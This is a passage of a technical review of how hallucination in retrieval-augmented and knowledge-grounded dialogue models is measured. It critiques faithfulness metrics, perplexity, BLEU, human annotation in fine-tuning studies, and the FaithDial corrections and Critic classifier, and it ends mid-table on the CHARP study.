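In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions using five methods of retrieving passages and, for comparison, without any passages. GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers, using the DeepEval toolkit.

| Condition | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|
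| Five retrieval methods | 0.893–0.902 | 0.658–0.701 |
| No passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The model without any text to be faithful to got the best faithfulness score. Bal and Puhan explain that DeepEval counts a claim against the answer only if it contradicts the context. In the notation used for Ragas, its score is

$$\frac{S + U}{S + C + U}.$$

With no context, nothing can support or contradict a claim, so $S$ and $C$ are both zero. The score is then 1 whatever the answer contains, and the Ragas formula would always give 0, so neither score measures anything about the model.

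The problem can also arise when there is a context. If a search program returns unrelated passages, they will contradict very little of the answer, so a score based on contradictions may rise as retrieval gets worse. The low answer relevancy did show that something was wrong, and Bal and Puhan recommend reading the two scores together. But measuring relevancy can't replace checking whether the context supports the answer, because a relevant answer can be entirely invented.

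This artefact is especially likely to affect studies that compare models with and without supplied knowledge. A score based on contradictions would make the model without knowledge look least prone to hallucination, while a score based on support would make its output look entirely hallucinated.

### When people and Ragas disagree

Meyer, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of LLM Fine-tuning Methods and Evaluation Metrics*, built a travel chatbot and found that a model that people liked got the lowest Ragas faithfulness score. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on travel discussions from Reddit. They trained each model once with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights at low precision, and once with RAFT, which mixes irrelevant documents into the training examples. They then trained the best of the four models further on preferred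 and rejected replies, and tested all the models on 37 questions.

| Model | Human rating | Ragas faithfulness | Ragas context precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RAFT and preference training | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2, original | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Mistral, RAFT | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Mistral, original | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2, QLoRA | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
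| Llama 2, RAFT | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, QLoRA | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Mistral with RAFT had the highest human rating of the four models in the first round of fine-tuning and the lowest faithfulness of all eight. Meyer and colleagues conclude that Ragas does not align with human evaluation, but their figures support a weaker conclusion, because most of the disagreement comes from this one model. The rank correlation between human rating and faithfulness is about 0.64 across all eight models and 0.82 without Mistral RAFT.

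The researchers rated the replies themselves, scoring overall quality from 1 to 5 rather than consistency with the retrieved text. A good travel tip could therefore earn a high rating even if it did not come from that text. Before rating the replies, they also removed surplus material, such as alternative answers and stray instructions to a travel agent. They did not do this for their other GPT-4 evaluations, so Ragas may also have scored the unedited replies.

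Context precision, in the last column, rates the retrieved passages rather than the reply, yet it is near zero for both RAFT models and about 0.5 for all the others. It recovers after preference training, which changes the model's weights and should not affect the search. The simplest explanation is that Ragas received different or faulty passages for the two RAFT models. If so, the low faithfulness scores could be correct for those passages but poor evidence of how the models treat good ones. The study is therefore weak evidence against Ragas and equally weak evidence that RAFT makes models unfaithful.

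### Perplexity and overlap with a reference reply

Some widely used scores do not compare the response with the passage at all. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a reply that a human wrote. If $y^*$ is the human reply and $x$ the model's input,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y^*|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log P_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The formula does not include the model's own response, so perplexity cannot show whether that response contains a hallucination. Perplexity also favours fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning minimises the sum in the formula on the training replies. A fine-tuned model will therefore usually have lower perplexity on new replies of the same kind, even if it is no more faithful.

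BLEU and ROUGE usually score the model's response by counting the words and phrases it shares with the human reply. Suppose the human wrote "It first opened in 1889, I think." A fine-tuned model that has learned this style might write "It first opened in 1899, I think", which has the wrong year but shares six of seven words, for a word-overlap F1 of 0.86. A prompted model's "The doors opened in 1889" is correct but scores 0.50. Honovich and colleagues avoided such scores because a conversation can continue in many acceptable ways, and the human reply is only one of them.

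Researchers nevertheless use overlap to decide which answers are hallucinations. Valjakka and colleagues list several papers that label an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE score against a reference falls below a cut-off. The cut-off is 0.3 in some papers and 0.5 in others, so an answer that scores 0.4 would count as correct under the first and hallucinated under the second.

Most reference replies in Wizard of Wikipedia contain material that the passage does not support, so a model can improve its perplexity and its overlap with these replies while making more unsupported statements.

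## Prompting and fine-tuning compared across four types of dialogue

Alghisi and colleagues made an early direct comparison of prompting and fine-tuning, using perplexity and human annotators. Perplexity was lower with fine-tuning in every setting. The annotators found fewer hallucinations after fine-tuning in task-oriented dialogue but many more in open-domain chat. The study is small and mostly counts conflicts with the dialogue history as hallucinations, so it provides less evidence about faithfulness to a knowledge passage than its design suggests.

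### Models, data and settings

The study used Llama-2 Chat and Mistral Instruct, two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 that much stronger models have since replaced. Their developers had already trained them to converse and follow instructions, so the study compares using a finished chat model as is with training it further on one dataset.

| Dialogue type | Dataset | Size | Average turns | Knowledge to draw on |
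|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-domain chat | DailyDialog | 13,000 dialogues | 8 | None |
| Knowledge-grounded | Wizard of Wikipedia | 20,000 dialogues | 9 | About 61 Wikipedia passages per turn |
| Task-oriented | DSTC9 Track 1 | 9,000 dialogues | 19 | 2,900 frequently asked questions (FAQs) |
| Question answering | NarrativeQA | 47,000 questions | 2 | 1,572 plot summaries |

DailyDialog contains written conversations from websites where people practise English. DSTC9 comes from a research competition, the ninth Dialogue System Technology Challenge, and covers seven domains, including restaurants, hotels and taxis. For task-oriented dialogue, the models also received a "dialogue state", which lists what the user has asked for so far. For knowledge-grounded dialogue, they received the topic of the conversation.

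The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA for up to ten passes through the training data. For prompting, they used short instructions without examples, although their definition of in-context learning includes examples. They seem to have chosen the blank instruction from the three candidates for knowledge-grounded dialogue with Mistral, since their analysis of the input shows no instruction for that case. None of the task-oriented instructions mentions the FAQs; the relevant entry just appeared in the input after the label "Knowledge:".

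The researchers also chose how randomly each model picks its next token, searching for the settings that gave the highest BLEU-4 on a tenth of the held-out data. BLEU-4 measures the phrases a response shares with the human reply, so this choice favours responses that resemble the human ones, whether or not they agree with the supplied context.

### One annotator and about 20 responses

Alghisi and colleagues recruited 75 crowdworkers and kept the work of 65 after quality checks. The annotators followed the Trento protocol, and for question answering they also judged whether each answer was "valid", meaning that it contained the right information. Each worked on five dialogues and was paid £9 an hour.

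Most responses had only one annotator, compared with seven in the original Trento study. Five annotators labelled the same two dialogues of each type, with an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.65. In Mousavi and colleagues' own trial, kappa averaged only 0.15 for contextualisation, the question that leads to the hallucination label. But the 0.65 covers the whole evaluation, so agreement about hallucination may have been lower.

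The paper does not state how many responses the annotators judged in each condition (one model, adapted in one way, with one kind of knowledge), but it was almost certainly 20. All 132 percentages in the human results are multiples of 5, as they would be with 20 responses. With 10 responses, scores such as 45% or 85% would be impossible, and with 40, some scores would almost certainly have ended in .5.

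Each score is based on 20 responses, so one response changes it by 5 points. When 9 of 20 responses succeed, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate runs from 26% to 66%. If two methods had true hallucination rates of 20% and 30%, comparing 20 responses from each would have about an 11% chance of detecting the difference.

### What the annotators found

The table shows how the share of responses labelled as hallucinated changed with fine-tuning. The models had gold knowledge, except in open-domain chat, where there was none.

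| Dialogue type | Llama-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Open-domain chat | About 30 points more | About 30 points more |
| Knowledge-grounded | Slightly fewer | More |
| Task-oriented | 10 points fewer | 10 points fewer |
| Question answering | Fewer | No change |

These figures are shares of all responses, whereas the original Trento study reported shares of the negative votes. Annotators could label a response as a hallucination only if they had marked it "Not Contextualized", so the contextualisation scores set an upper limit on the number of hallucinations recorded. The scores below are percentages of responses judged contextualised.

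| Dialogue type | Knowledge | Llama-2 prompted | Llama-2 fine-tuned | Mistral prompted | Mistral fine-tuned | Human reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-domain chat | None | 85 | 45 | 90 | 55 | 95 |
| Knowledge-grounded | None | 70 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| | Retrieved | 75 | 65 | 75 | 95 | |
| | Gold | 90 | 80 | 90 | 80 | |
| Task-oriented | None | 70 | 70 | 70 | 85 | 95 |
| | Retrieved | 65 | 90 | 65 | 85 | |
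| | Gold | 40 | 85 | 55 | 75 | |
| Question answering | None | 50 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 90 |
| | Retrieved | 70 | 45 | 40 | 30 | |
| | Gold | 90 | 85 | 75 | 70 | |

In knowledge-grounded dialogue with gold knowledge, 90% of prompted Llama-2's 20 replies were contextualised, so annotators labelled at most 2 as hallucinated. The slight improvement from fine-tuning is therefore a difference of one or two replies. Mistral's deterioration is also small, since annotators labelled at most 4 of its 20 fine-tuned replies as hallucinated. Llama-2's improvement in question answering is small too, since prompting produced at most 2 hallucinated answers.

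The 10-point drop in task-oriented dialogue amounts to about two replies per model. If annotators flagged 4 of 20 prompted replies and 2 of 20 fine-tuned ones, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about two times in three. A real benefit is more plausible because other scores also improved. Incoherent replies fell by about 20 points for both models, and for Llama-2, generic replies fell by 15 points and unhelpful ones by 10.

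The open-domain result is much harder to attribute to chance. Hallucinations increased, and incoherent replies rose by about 25 percentage points. Contextualised replies fell in both models, from 17 to 9 of 20 for Llama-2 and from 18 to 11 of 20 for Mistral. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as either drop only about 2–3% of the time.

### Perplexity pointed the other way

Fine-tuning gave lower (better) perplexity than prompting in all 20 comparisons. The table shows scores with gold knowledge, except in open-domain chat, where the models received no knowledge.

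| Dialogue type | Llama-2 prompted | Llama-2 fine-tuned | Mistral prompted | Mistral fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-domain chat | 64.1 | 5.7 | 14.2 | 6.4 |
| Knowledge-grounded | 24.4 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| Task-oriented | 23.8 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| Question answering | 298.2 | 5.0 | 16.7 | 4.9 |

The researchers repeated each fine-tuning run three times, and the standard deviation was never above 0.06, so these differences are not noise. In open-domain chat, Llama-2's perplexity improved more than tenfold, but the number of contextualised replies almost halved.

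Perplexity inherently favours fine-tuned models, but the extreme figure in question answering is mostly due to answer length. The reference answers average just over four tokens, while a prompted chat model tends to begin a long answer and so assigns a low probability to the short name or phrase that the human wrote. In Alghisi and colleagues' human evaluation, 80% of the prompted models' answers with gold knowledge were valid, compared with 75% for fine-tuned Llama-2 and 70% for fine-tuned Mistral.

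The study's perplexity scores are misleading on their own, because its human evaluation produced a different result. *The Oracle Has Spoken* (Chen, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the study as finding fine-tuning superior to in-context learning and criticises its use of perplexity, but does not mention the human evaluation.

### Inconsistent with what?

Alghisi and colleagues call a response hallucinated if it is inconsistent with the dialogue history, except in question answering, where they call it hallucinated if it is inconsistent with the gold knowledge.

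In the conversation about armadillos, the user asks whether they are native to a Spanish-speaking part of the world. If the model replied that armadillos live only in Australia, it would contradict the Wikipedia passage but nothing that either speaker had said. An annotator who followed the definition would have no reason to call the reply hallucinated. Likewise, in task-oriented dialogue, the model could misreport a hotel's pet policy and still be consistent with the user's requests.

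The results therefore do not measure how often replies contradicted or added to Wikipedia in knowledge-grounded dialogue, or misstated the FAQs in task-oriented dialogue. Only question answering directly tested agreement with a passage, and the recorded difference there was one or two answers for Llama-2 and none for Mistral. Fine-tuned models also learned to give very short answers, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong, and annotators called more of these answers generic.

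Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) surveyed human evaluations of hallucination in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* and found that definitions and terminology varied substantially. The four results here come from a single study, but its definition of hallucination changes between them, so it would be a mistake to average them into one effect of fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuned models copied more

The automatic scores say more about the use of the passage. The researchers measured Knowledge F1, the word overlap between a response and the passage, on a part of Wizard of Wikipedia whose documents did not occur in training. With gold knowledge, the scores out of 100 were:

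| | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 26 | 76 |
| Mistral | 26 | 68 |
| Human reply | 38 | 38 |

Since recall cannot exceed 1, a Knowledge F1 of $F$ (on a scale from 0 to 1) implies a minimum precision:

$$\text{precision} \geq \frac{F}{2 - F}.$$

This means that on average at least 62% of the words in a fine-tuned Llama-2 reply also occur in the passage, compared with at least 15% for prompted Llama-2. The true figure for prompted Llama-2 may be higher, because a long reply could take most of its words from the passage and still score low if it used only a little of the text.

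Fine-tuned Llama-2 shared twice as much wording with the passage as the human wizards did, although it had learned from wizards' replies. This may be because the wizards reworded the passage in many ways that are hard to predict, while copying is a safe guess for the next word. Choosing the decoding settings by BLEU may also have favoured copying.

A reply that consists mostly of words from the passage has less room for invented material, so fine-tuning probably reduced unsupported additions in this setting. But one changed date can still make a copied sentence false, and nobody checked these replies against the passages. Copying may also lower the contextualisation score, because a sentence lifted from Wikipedia can easily ignore what the user just said. With gold knowledge, fine-tuned Llama-2 scored 80% on contextualisation, while prompted Llama-2 scored 90%.

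In task-oriented dialogue, fine-tuning also raised the overlap with gold knowledge, from 21 to 43 for Llama-2 and from 29 to 43 for Mistral. Some of this gain may come from memorisation, because 82% of the knowledge used in testing also appeared in training. Fine-tuned Llama-2 scored 34 even when it received no FAQ entry, close to the human reply's 38. On turns that needed an entry absent from training, its score without knowledge fell to 26. With gold knowledge it reached 45 on those turns, compared with 24 for the prompted version, so most of the difference does not depend on memorisation.

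### Which parts of the input mattered

Alghisi and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the response, using integrated gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced this method, which compares the real input $x$ with an uninformative baseline $x'$. For text, the baseline can be a vector of zeros in place of each token's usual numbers. If $F$ is the model's output, such as the probability of the next word, the contribution of input number $i$ is

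$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, measures how strongly the output responds to $x_i$ at each point, and adds up the results. Suppose the output equals a single input until both reach 1, then stays at 1. If the real input is 2, a small change has no effect, so the local slope alone would suggest that the input did not matter. Integrated gradients starts at 0 and includes the rise, so it gives the input a contribution of 1.

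*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explains that the contributions always add up to the difference in output between the real input and the baseline. But they depend on choices the researcher makes beforehand. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the mathematical arguments for the method fix the path in advance, and a different baseline can also change the scores.

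The researchers computed the scores with *Inseq* (2023), an open-source Python library for analysing text generation. They kept the quarter of input tokens with the largest contributions, counted how many fell in each segment and adjusted for the segment's length. If segment $s$ has $n_s$ tokens, of which $k_s$ are in the top quarter, its share is

$$\text{share}(s) = \frac{k_s/n_s}{\sum_j k_j/n_j}.$$

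This adjustment makes short segments look important. If one of two topic tokens and 25 of 100 passage tokens are in the top quarter, the topic gets a share of 67% and the passage 33%.

| Dialogue type and model | Method | Instruction | Topic or dialogue state | Dialogue history | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-grounded, Llama-2 | Prompted | 22% | 29% | 16% | 34% |
| | Fine-tuned | – | 39% | 14% | 47% |
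| Knowledge-grounded, Mistral | Prompted | – | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| | Fine-tuned | – | 66% | 11% | 23% |
| Task-oriented, Llama-2 | Prompted | 26% | 20% | 16% | 38% |
| | Fine-tuned | – | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Task-oriented, Mistral | Prompted | 69% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| | Fine-tuned | – | 15% | 29% | 56% |

The knowledge segment has a larger share after fine-tuning in all four cases, partly because fine-tuned models receive no instruction, so the shares of the other segments must add up to 100%. If we also exclude the instruction when calculating shares for the prompted models, Llama-2's knowledge share in knowledge-grounded dialogue rises only from 43% to 47%. In task-oriented dialogue, it still rises from 51% to 65%, and Mistral's rises from 31% to 56%.

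Alghisi and colleagues connect this to the human results, because prompted models both did worse and had lower knowledge shares in task-oriented dialogue. The link is plausible but weak, since fine-tuning halved the share of the dialogue history for Llama-2, yet annotators found fewer conflicts with that history. A large share also does not mean that the model used the text correctly, because a model that changes 1889 to 1899 may still depend heavily on the passage it misquotes.

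### Does the best method depend on the task?

The paper concludes that the best technique depends on the type of dialogue and the base model. Twenty responses per condition are too few to settle this with a single comparison, but combining the two models and all the knowledge conditions gives larger samples.

| Dialogue type | Contextualised, prompted | Contextualised, fine-tuned | Appropriate, prompted | Appropriate, fine-tuned |
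|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-domain chat | 88% | 50% | 83% | 53% |
| Knowledge-grounded | 80% | 78% | 75% | 73% |
| Task-oriented | 61% | 82% | 55% | 78% |

Which method works better seems to depend on the type of dialogue. On both questions, prompting was clearly ahead in open-domain chat and fine-tuning was clearly ahead in task-oriented dialogue. The responses are not fully independent, since the same dialogues recur across conditions, but the gaps are probably too large for this to explain them. In question answering, 58% of prompted answers and 45% of fine-tuned answers were contextualised, but about the same share were valid (42% and 44%).

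The evidence that the base model matters is weaker. It rests mainly on knowledge-grounded dialogue, where fine-tuning lowered Llama-2's contextualisation from 78% to 68% and raised Mistral's from 82% to 88%. If fine-tuning affected both models equally, chance would still produce a divergence this large roughly one time in ten. With gold knowledge, fine-tuning lowered both models' contextualisation from 90% to 80%.

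Each dialogue type is also represented by only one dataset, so the differences between types may come from the particular datasets, such as DailyDialog or DSTC9. Prompting may have done badly in task-oriented dialogue because the prompts were short. Supplying the correct FAQ entry lowered prompted Llama-2's contextualisation from 70% to 40%, and a chat model given an unexplained block of text might well answer from it and ignore the conversation. An instruction explaining what the entry was for, or a few worked examples, might have closed much of the gap. Alghisi and colleagues note that they could not test models larger than 7 billion parameters and that other crowdworkers might have judged the responses differently.

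### Why fine-tuning may have hurt open-domain chat

The study does not test why both fine-tuned models did so badly in open-domain chat, so any explanation is conjecture. A good explanation should account for the grammar as well as the hallucinations, since annotators found 95% of the prompted models' replies grammatically correct but only 65% of the fine-tuned models'. The human replies in DailyDialog, which come from websites for English learners, also scored 95%, so the source of the data does not seem to explain the bad grammar.

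The decoding settings could explain all of this. BLEU-4 was below 1 out of 100 for every model in open-domain chat, because a casual remark can have many good replies that share no phrases. BLEU would then have barely separated good settings from bad ones, and a search for the highest score might have picked settings that were too random for the fine-tuned models. Very random word choice produces bad grammar, incoherence and contradictions together. Generating the replies again with the same low-randomness setting for every model would test this explanation.

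The training data may also have encouraged the model to invent details. When one friend asks another about a trip, the reply might be "Great, but Anna was ill the whole time", even though the conversation hasn't mentioned Anna before. Human writers can make up a shared past for their characters. A model trained on such replies may learn to introduce people and events too, and some of these will contradict what the user has said. Open-domain chat has no knowledge passage for the model to draw on instead.

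Another possibility is that further training damaged skills the models already had. Llama-2 Chat and Mistral Instruct had already been trained extensively on conversation, and fine-tuning on a narrow dataset of short exchanges could have overwritten some of what they had learned. Chen and colleagues started from Pythia models, which had no chat training, and fine-tuned them on general collections of conversations. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, improved from 0.89 to 0.96 on an automatic coherence score. This fits the idea that a model's earlier training affects how it responds to fine-tuning, although the data and measures also differed.

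In the same experiment, the score for groundedness, or overlap with the supplied context, fell from 0.87 to 0.63 after fine-tuning, the only dialogue score that got worse. The drop may reflect less repetition rather than a loss of faithfulness, because the models had tended to repeat their prompts before fine-tuning, and repetition raises an overlap score.

Finally, the annotation may have exaggerated the gap. Chat models often restate the user's message before replying, which gives annotators an obvious reason to choose "Contextualized" and so skip the question about inconsistency. A brief reply in the style of DailyDialog doesn't include this restatement, so annotators may have recorded its errors more often.

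## Fine-tuning on corrected dialogues and its side effects

Most human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia contain something the knowledge passage does not support, and a model fine-tuned on those replies learns to do the same. Researchers had workers rewrite thousands of the replies and trained models on the corrected dialogues. The new models made far fewer unsupported statements, but they also tended to repeat the whole passage when only part of it answered the user's question. The standard automatic score for these dialogues does not penalize this.

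### How models learn to add unsupported material

For the 2022 audit by Dziri and colleagues, linguists labelled 200 of these replies and judged 62% of them wholly or partly unsupported. About half of these hallucinations were opinions, feelings or personal experiences, and many others were facts from outside the passage.

*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) reprints a typical case. A user terrified of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The passage defines surfing as a water sport in which the rider travels on the forward or deep face of a moving wave. The wizard answers that they absolutely love to surf and that riding the forward face of a wave is exhilarating.

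Fine-tuning on this reply raises the probability of every token in it. Training on "forward face", which comes from the passage, teaches the model to draw on the passage, but the model has to learn to predict "I absolutely love to surf" from other cues, such as the question "Do you surf?" After enough examples like this, it will answer personal questions with invented experiences.

The loss also penalises a model for being more careful than its data. Suppose that in some type of situation a share $q$ of the human replies open with a personal claim, and the model gives such an opening the probability $p$. The average loss for this choice is

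$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. If $q$ is 0.62, a model that matches the data has a loss of 0.66, while a model that makes personal claims only 10% of the time has a loss of 1.47.

By this reasoning, hallucinations should be about as common in a trained model's replies as in its training data, but for some models they were more common. The audit covered three fine-tuned models and two other datasets of conversations based on reference texts, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. DoHA processes the passage and the dialogue history separately, and CTRL is the version of GPT-2 with control signals. The table shows the percentage of replies that the linguists judged wholly or partly unsupported.

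| Dataset | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0 | 81.2 | 68.5 | 36.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5 | 81.5 | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| TopicalChat | 63.9 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2 exceeded the human rate by 15 to 19 points on all three datasets, which is too much to attribute to chance with 200 replies per figure. On Wizard of Wikipedia, its replies were also more often entirely unsupported (66.0%, compared with 19.7% of the human replies). DoHA exceeded the human rate by 6.5 points on the same dataset, which could be chance. CTRL did much better than the human writers on that dataset, but about the same as them on the other two.

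Dziri and colleagues suggest, but do not test, several reasons why a model might produce more hallucinations than its training data contains. One is exposure bias. During training the model always continues from words that a human wrote, but in use it continues from its own, so an early mistake can lead to others. They also suspect that choosing words randomly during generation contributes, because they think the most probable reply is often the faithful one.

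The sampling method might also have increased the rate. The models used nucleus sampling at 0.6, which samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens that together cover at least 60% of the probability. If a personal opening had a probability of 62% and began with a single token, this rule would discard every alternative and the rate would rise to 100%. Real probabilities are spread over many tokens, so the effect would be smaller, but the rule still favours whatever is most common in the training data.

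### Rewriting the replies

Several of the same researchers then built FaithDial, a corrected version of Wizard of Wikipedia. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, tested them, checked their work daily and ended up with ten. In FaithDial, the wizard is a bot that may use only the passage, while the user can still say anything. The workers first labelled each of the wizard's replies and then edited it according to the label:

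| Original reply | Edit |
|---|---|
| Contains unsupported information | Replace that information with something from the passage |
| Generic, such as "That's nice" | Add content from the passage |
| Supported, but ignores the user | Make it fit the conversation and keep it faithful |
| Supported and cooperative | None |

Workers had to paraphrase the passage, and an automatic check stopped them from copying segments of it. If the passage didn't answer the user's question, the reply had to say that the bot didn't know and offer something relevant from the passage. In the corrected surfing dialogue, the bot says that it can't surf because it is virtual, sympathises about the sharks and explains how a surfer rides a wave. The user's next message had asked where the wizard liked to surf, which no longer made sense, so the worker replaced it with a question about waves outside the ocean.

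The workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the user's messages. The edited dataset has 5,649 dialogues, 4,094 of them for training. Three new workers judged 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% faithful. The editing workers had labeled only 20.9% of the original replies faithful.

The corrections made admissions of ignorance very common. A linguist examined 45 of the dialogues and found unanswerable questions in almost half. On average, the workers had turned a third of the wizard's replies within a conversation into such admissions. Training on FaithDial therefore gives a model many examples in which the right reply is to say "I don't know" and then describe the passage anyway.

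Dziri and colleagues also give a formal definition of faithfulness. Let $u_n$ be the reply, $\mathcal{H}$ the dialogue history and $\mathcal{K}$ the knowledge for that turn. The reply is faithful if

$$\exists\, \Gamma \subseteq \mathcal{K},\ \Gamma \neq \varnothing : \ \Gamma \vDash u_n,$$

meaning that some part of the knowledge entails the reply. The history $\mathcal{H}$ does not appear in the condition. A reply that correctly repeats something the user said can therefore fail, and one that ignores the user completely can pass. The editing rules did require replies to fit the conversation, but the main automatic score follows the definition.

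### The Critic and the contrastive loss

That score comes from the Critic, a classifier that judges whether a reply is faithful to the passage without seeing the conversation. A model's Critic rate is the percentage of its replies that the Critic flags as unfaithful. The researchers made the Critic by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on 34,000 replies. About 14,000 were original replies that workers had labelled as hallucinations, and the other 20,000 were faithful replies, most of them rewritten. The Critic correctly classified 86.5% of held-out replies of the same kind and 71.6% of those in BEGIN, the earlier test set of model-written replies.

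The researchers also tried to make fine-tuning itself more sensitive to hallucinations. Ordinary training shows a model good replies but never tells it which specific replies to avoid. They therefore added a second loss, InfoNCE, that compares a faithful reply with unfaithful ones:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0} + e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_k}}.$$

Here $s_0$ is the score of the faithful reply, and $s_1$ to $s_k$ are the scores of the unfaithful ones. A reply's score is the inner product of a vector representing the reply and a vector representing the conversation and the passage. The loss falls as the faithful reply's score rises relative to the others. With eight unfaithful replies and all nine scores equal, the loss is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. If the faithful reply's score is 3 higher than each of the others, the loss drops to about 0.34.

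Some of the unfaithful replies were the hallucinations that workers had found in Wizard of Wikipedia. The researchers generated others by swapping verbs or names in the passage and giving the altered text to a model trained on the original dialogues. Its replies sounded plausible but were inconsistent with the real passage.

Researchers trained T5, a language model from Google, in several ways and tested each version on FaithDial conversations. Three people also rated 200 replies from each version.

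| Training of T5 | Flagged by the Critic | Hallucinated according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 46.5% | 55.8% |
| FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| FaithDial with InfoNCE | 1.4% | 19.9% |

The corrected data helped, although there was much less of it. Human raters found less than half as many hallucinations after training on FaithDial, and they rated the faithful replies as more cooperative (3.63 out of 4, compared with 2.97). The benefit carried over to other datasets. On TopicalChat, human raters put the hallucination rate at 71.4% for T5 trained on TopicalChat itself and 41.0% for T5 trained on FaithDial.

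The advantage of InfoNCE is less certain. The Critic rate fell by two thirds, but the rate judged by people fell by only 3.3 points, or about seven replies in 200. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, though two independent samples of that size would often differ by that much by chance.

The Critic evidently misses most of the hallucinations in these replies. Even if all its flags were correct, it caught at most about a fifth of the hallucinations people found after ordinary training on FaithDial (4.3 out of 23.2), and about 7% with InfoNCE. This may be because the Critic learned to recognise style. Its examples of hallucination all came from the original wizards, and most of its faithful examples came from the ten editors. A model fine-tuned on FaithDial imitates the editors' phrasing, so the Critic may miss its errors.

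### Subtracting the tendency to hallucinate

Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, took a different approach, which changes the weights after fine-tuning. The method builds on the idea that the difference between two versions of a model can represent a behaviour. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on ordinary dialogue data. Call its weights $\theta_0$.
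2. Fine-tune a copy of this model on hallucinated replies only, to get an "anti-expert" with weights $\theta_{AE}$.
3. Compute the difference $\tau = \theta_{AE} - \theta_0$, which shows how each weight changed as the model learned to hallucinate.
4. Subtract this change from the original model, most strongly where it matters to hallucination and least where it matters to ordinary dialogue.

An older method called task arithmetic uses a single factor for the subtraction, $\theta' = \theta_0 - \lambda\tau$, so it treats all weights alike. Elastic Weight Removal estimates the importance of each weight with an approximation of its Fisher information,

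$$f = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial \log P_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta}\right)^2.$$

This number is large if a small change to the weight would alter the probability of the replies in the dataset $D$ a lot. The method computes one value, $f_0$, for the original model on the dialogue data and another, $f_\tau$, for the change $\tau$ on the hallucinated data. The new weight is

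$$\theta' = (1-w)\,\theta_0 - w\,\tau, \qquad w = \frac{\lambda_1 f_\tau}{\lambda_0 f_0 + \lambda_1 f_\tau},$$

where the researchers choose $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ to set the overall strength. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and rose by 0.10 in the anti-expert. If the weight matters mostly to ordinary dialogue and $w$ is 0.1, it becomes 0.44. If it matters mostly to hallucination and $w$ is 0.9, it becomes −0.04, so the method has all but removed it.

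Daheim and colleagues used FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that had already learned to follow instructions for many tasks. The published Critic rates on FaithDial now form a neat sequence:

| Model, fine-tuned on FaithDial | Critic rate |
|---|---|
| T5 | 4.3% |
| T5 with InfoNCE | 1.4% |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.3% |
| FLAN-T5 with Elastic Weight Removal | 0.1% |

The sequence probably overstates the progress. The drop to 0.3% required only a different starting model and a different way of choosing words. T5 had used nucleus sampling, while FLAN-T5 used beam search, which looks for the most probable whole reply and involves no random choices. The last step, from 0.3% to 0.1%, amounts to about seven replies in a test set of roughly 3,500, and plain task arithmetic also reached 0.1%. At this level the Critic can no longer be used to distinguish good models. The human-edited replies in FaithDial have a Critic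 rate of 0.4%, although people judged 5.6% of a sample unfaithful.

The method made a larger difference on the original Wizard of Wikipedia, where it lowered FLAN-T5's Critic rate from 24.3% to 18.1%. Three graduate students judged 72.3% of the plain model's replies to be fully supported by the passage, compared with 85.5% with CTRL's control signals and 96.8% with both the control signals and Elastic Weight Removal. But the version with both scored lower than the plain model on cooperativeness (1.50 versus 1.74 on a scale from 1 to 3), and its replies copied more of the passage.

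Daheim and colleagues partly offset the copying by adding a second difference, taken from a model trained on replies that paraphrase well. The resulting model paraphrased slightly more than the plain model and was slightly more faithful (75.1%), but was still less cooperative.

### Hiding the conversation from the model

A model could get a low Critic rate by rephrasing the passage without using what the user said. Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *CHARP* by removing parts of the conversation. They fine-tuned GODEL, a relative of T5 with extra training on dialogue, on FaithDial. In different runs, they shortened the conversation during training, testing, or both, but always included the passage.

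| Conversation in training | Conversation in testing | Overlap with human reply (BLEU) | Critic rate | Similarity to passage |
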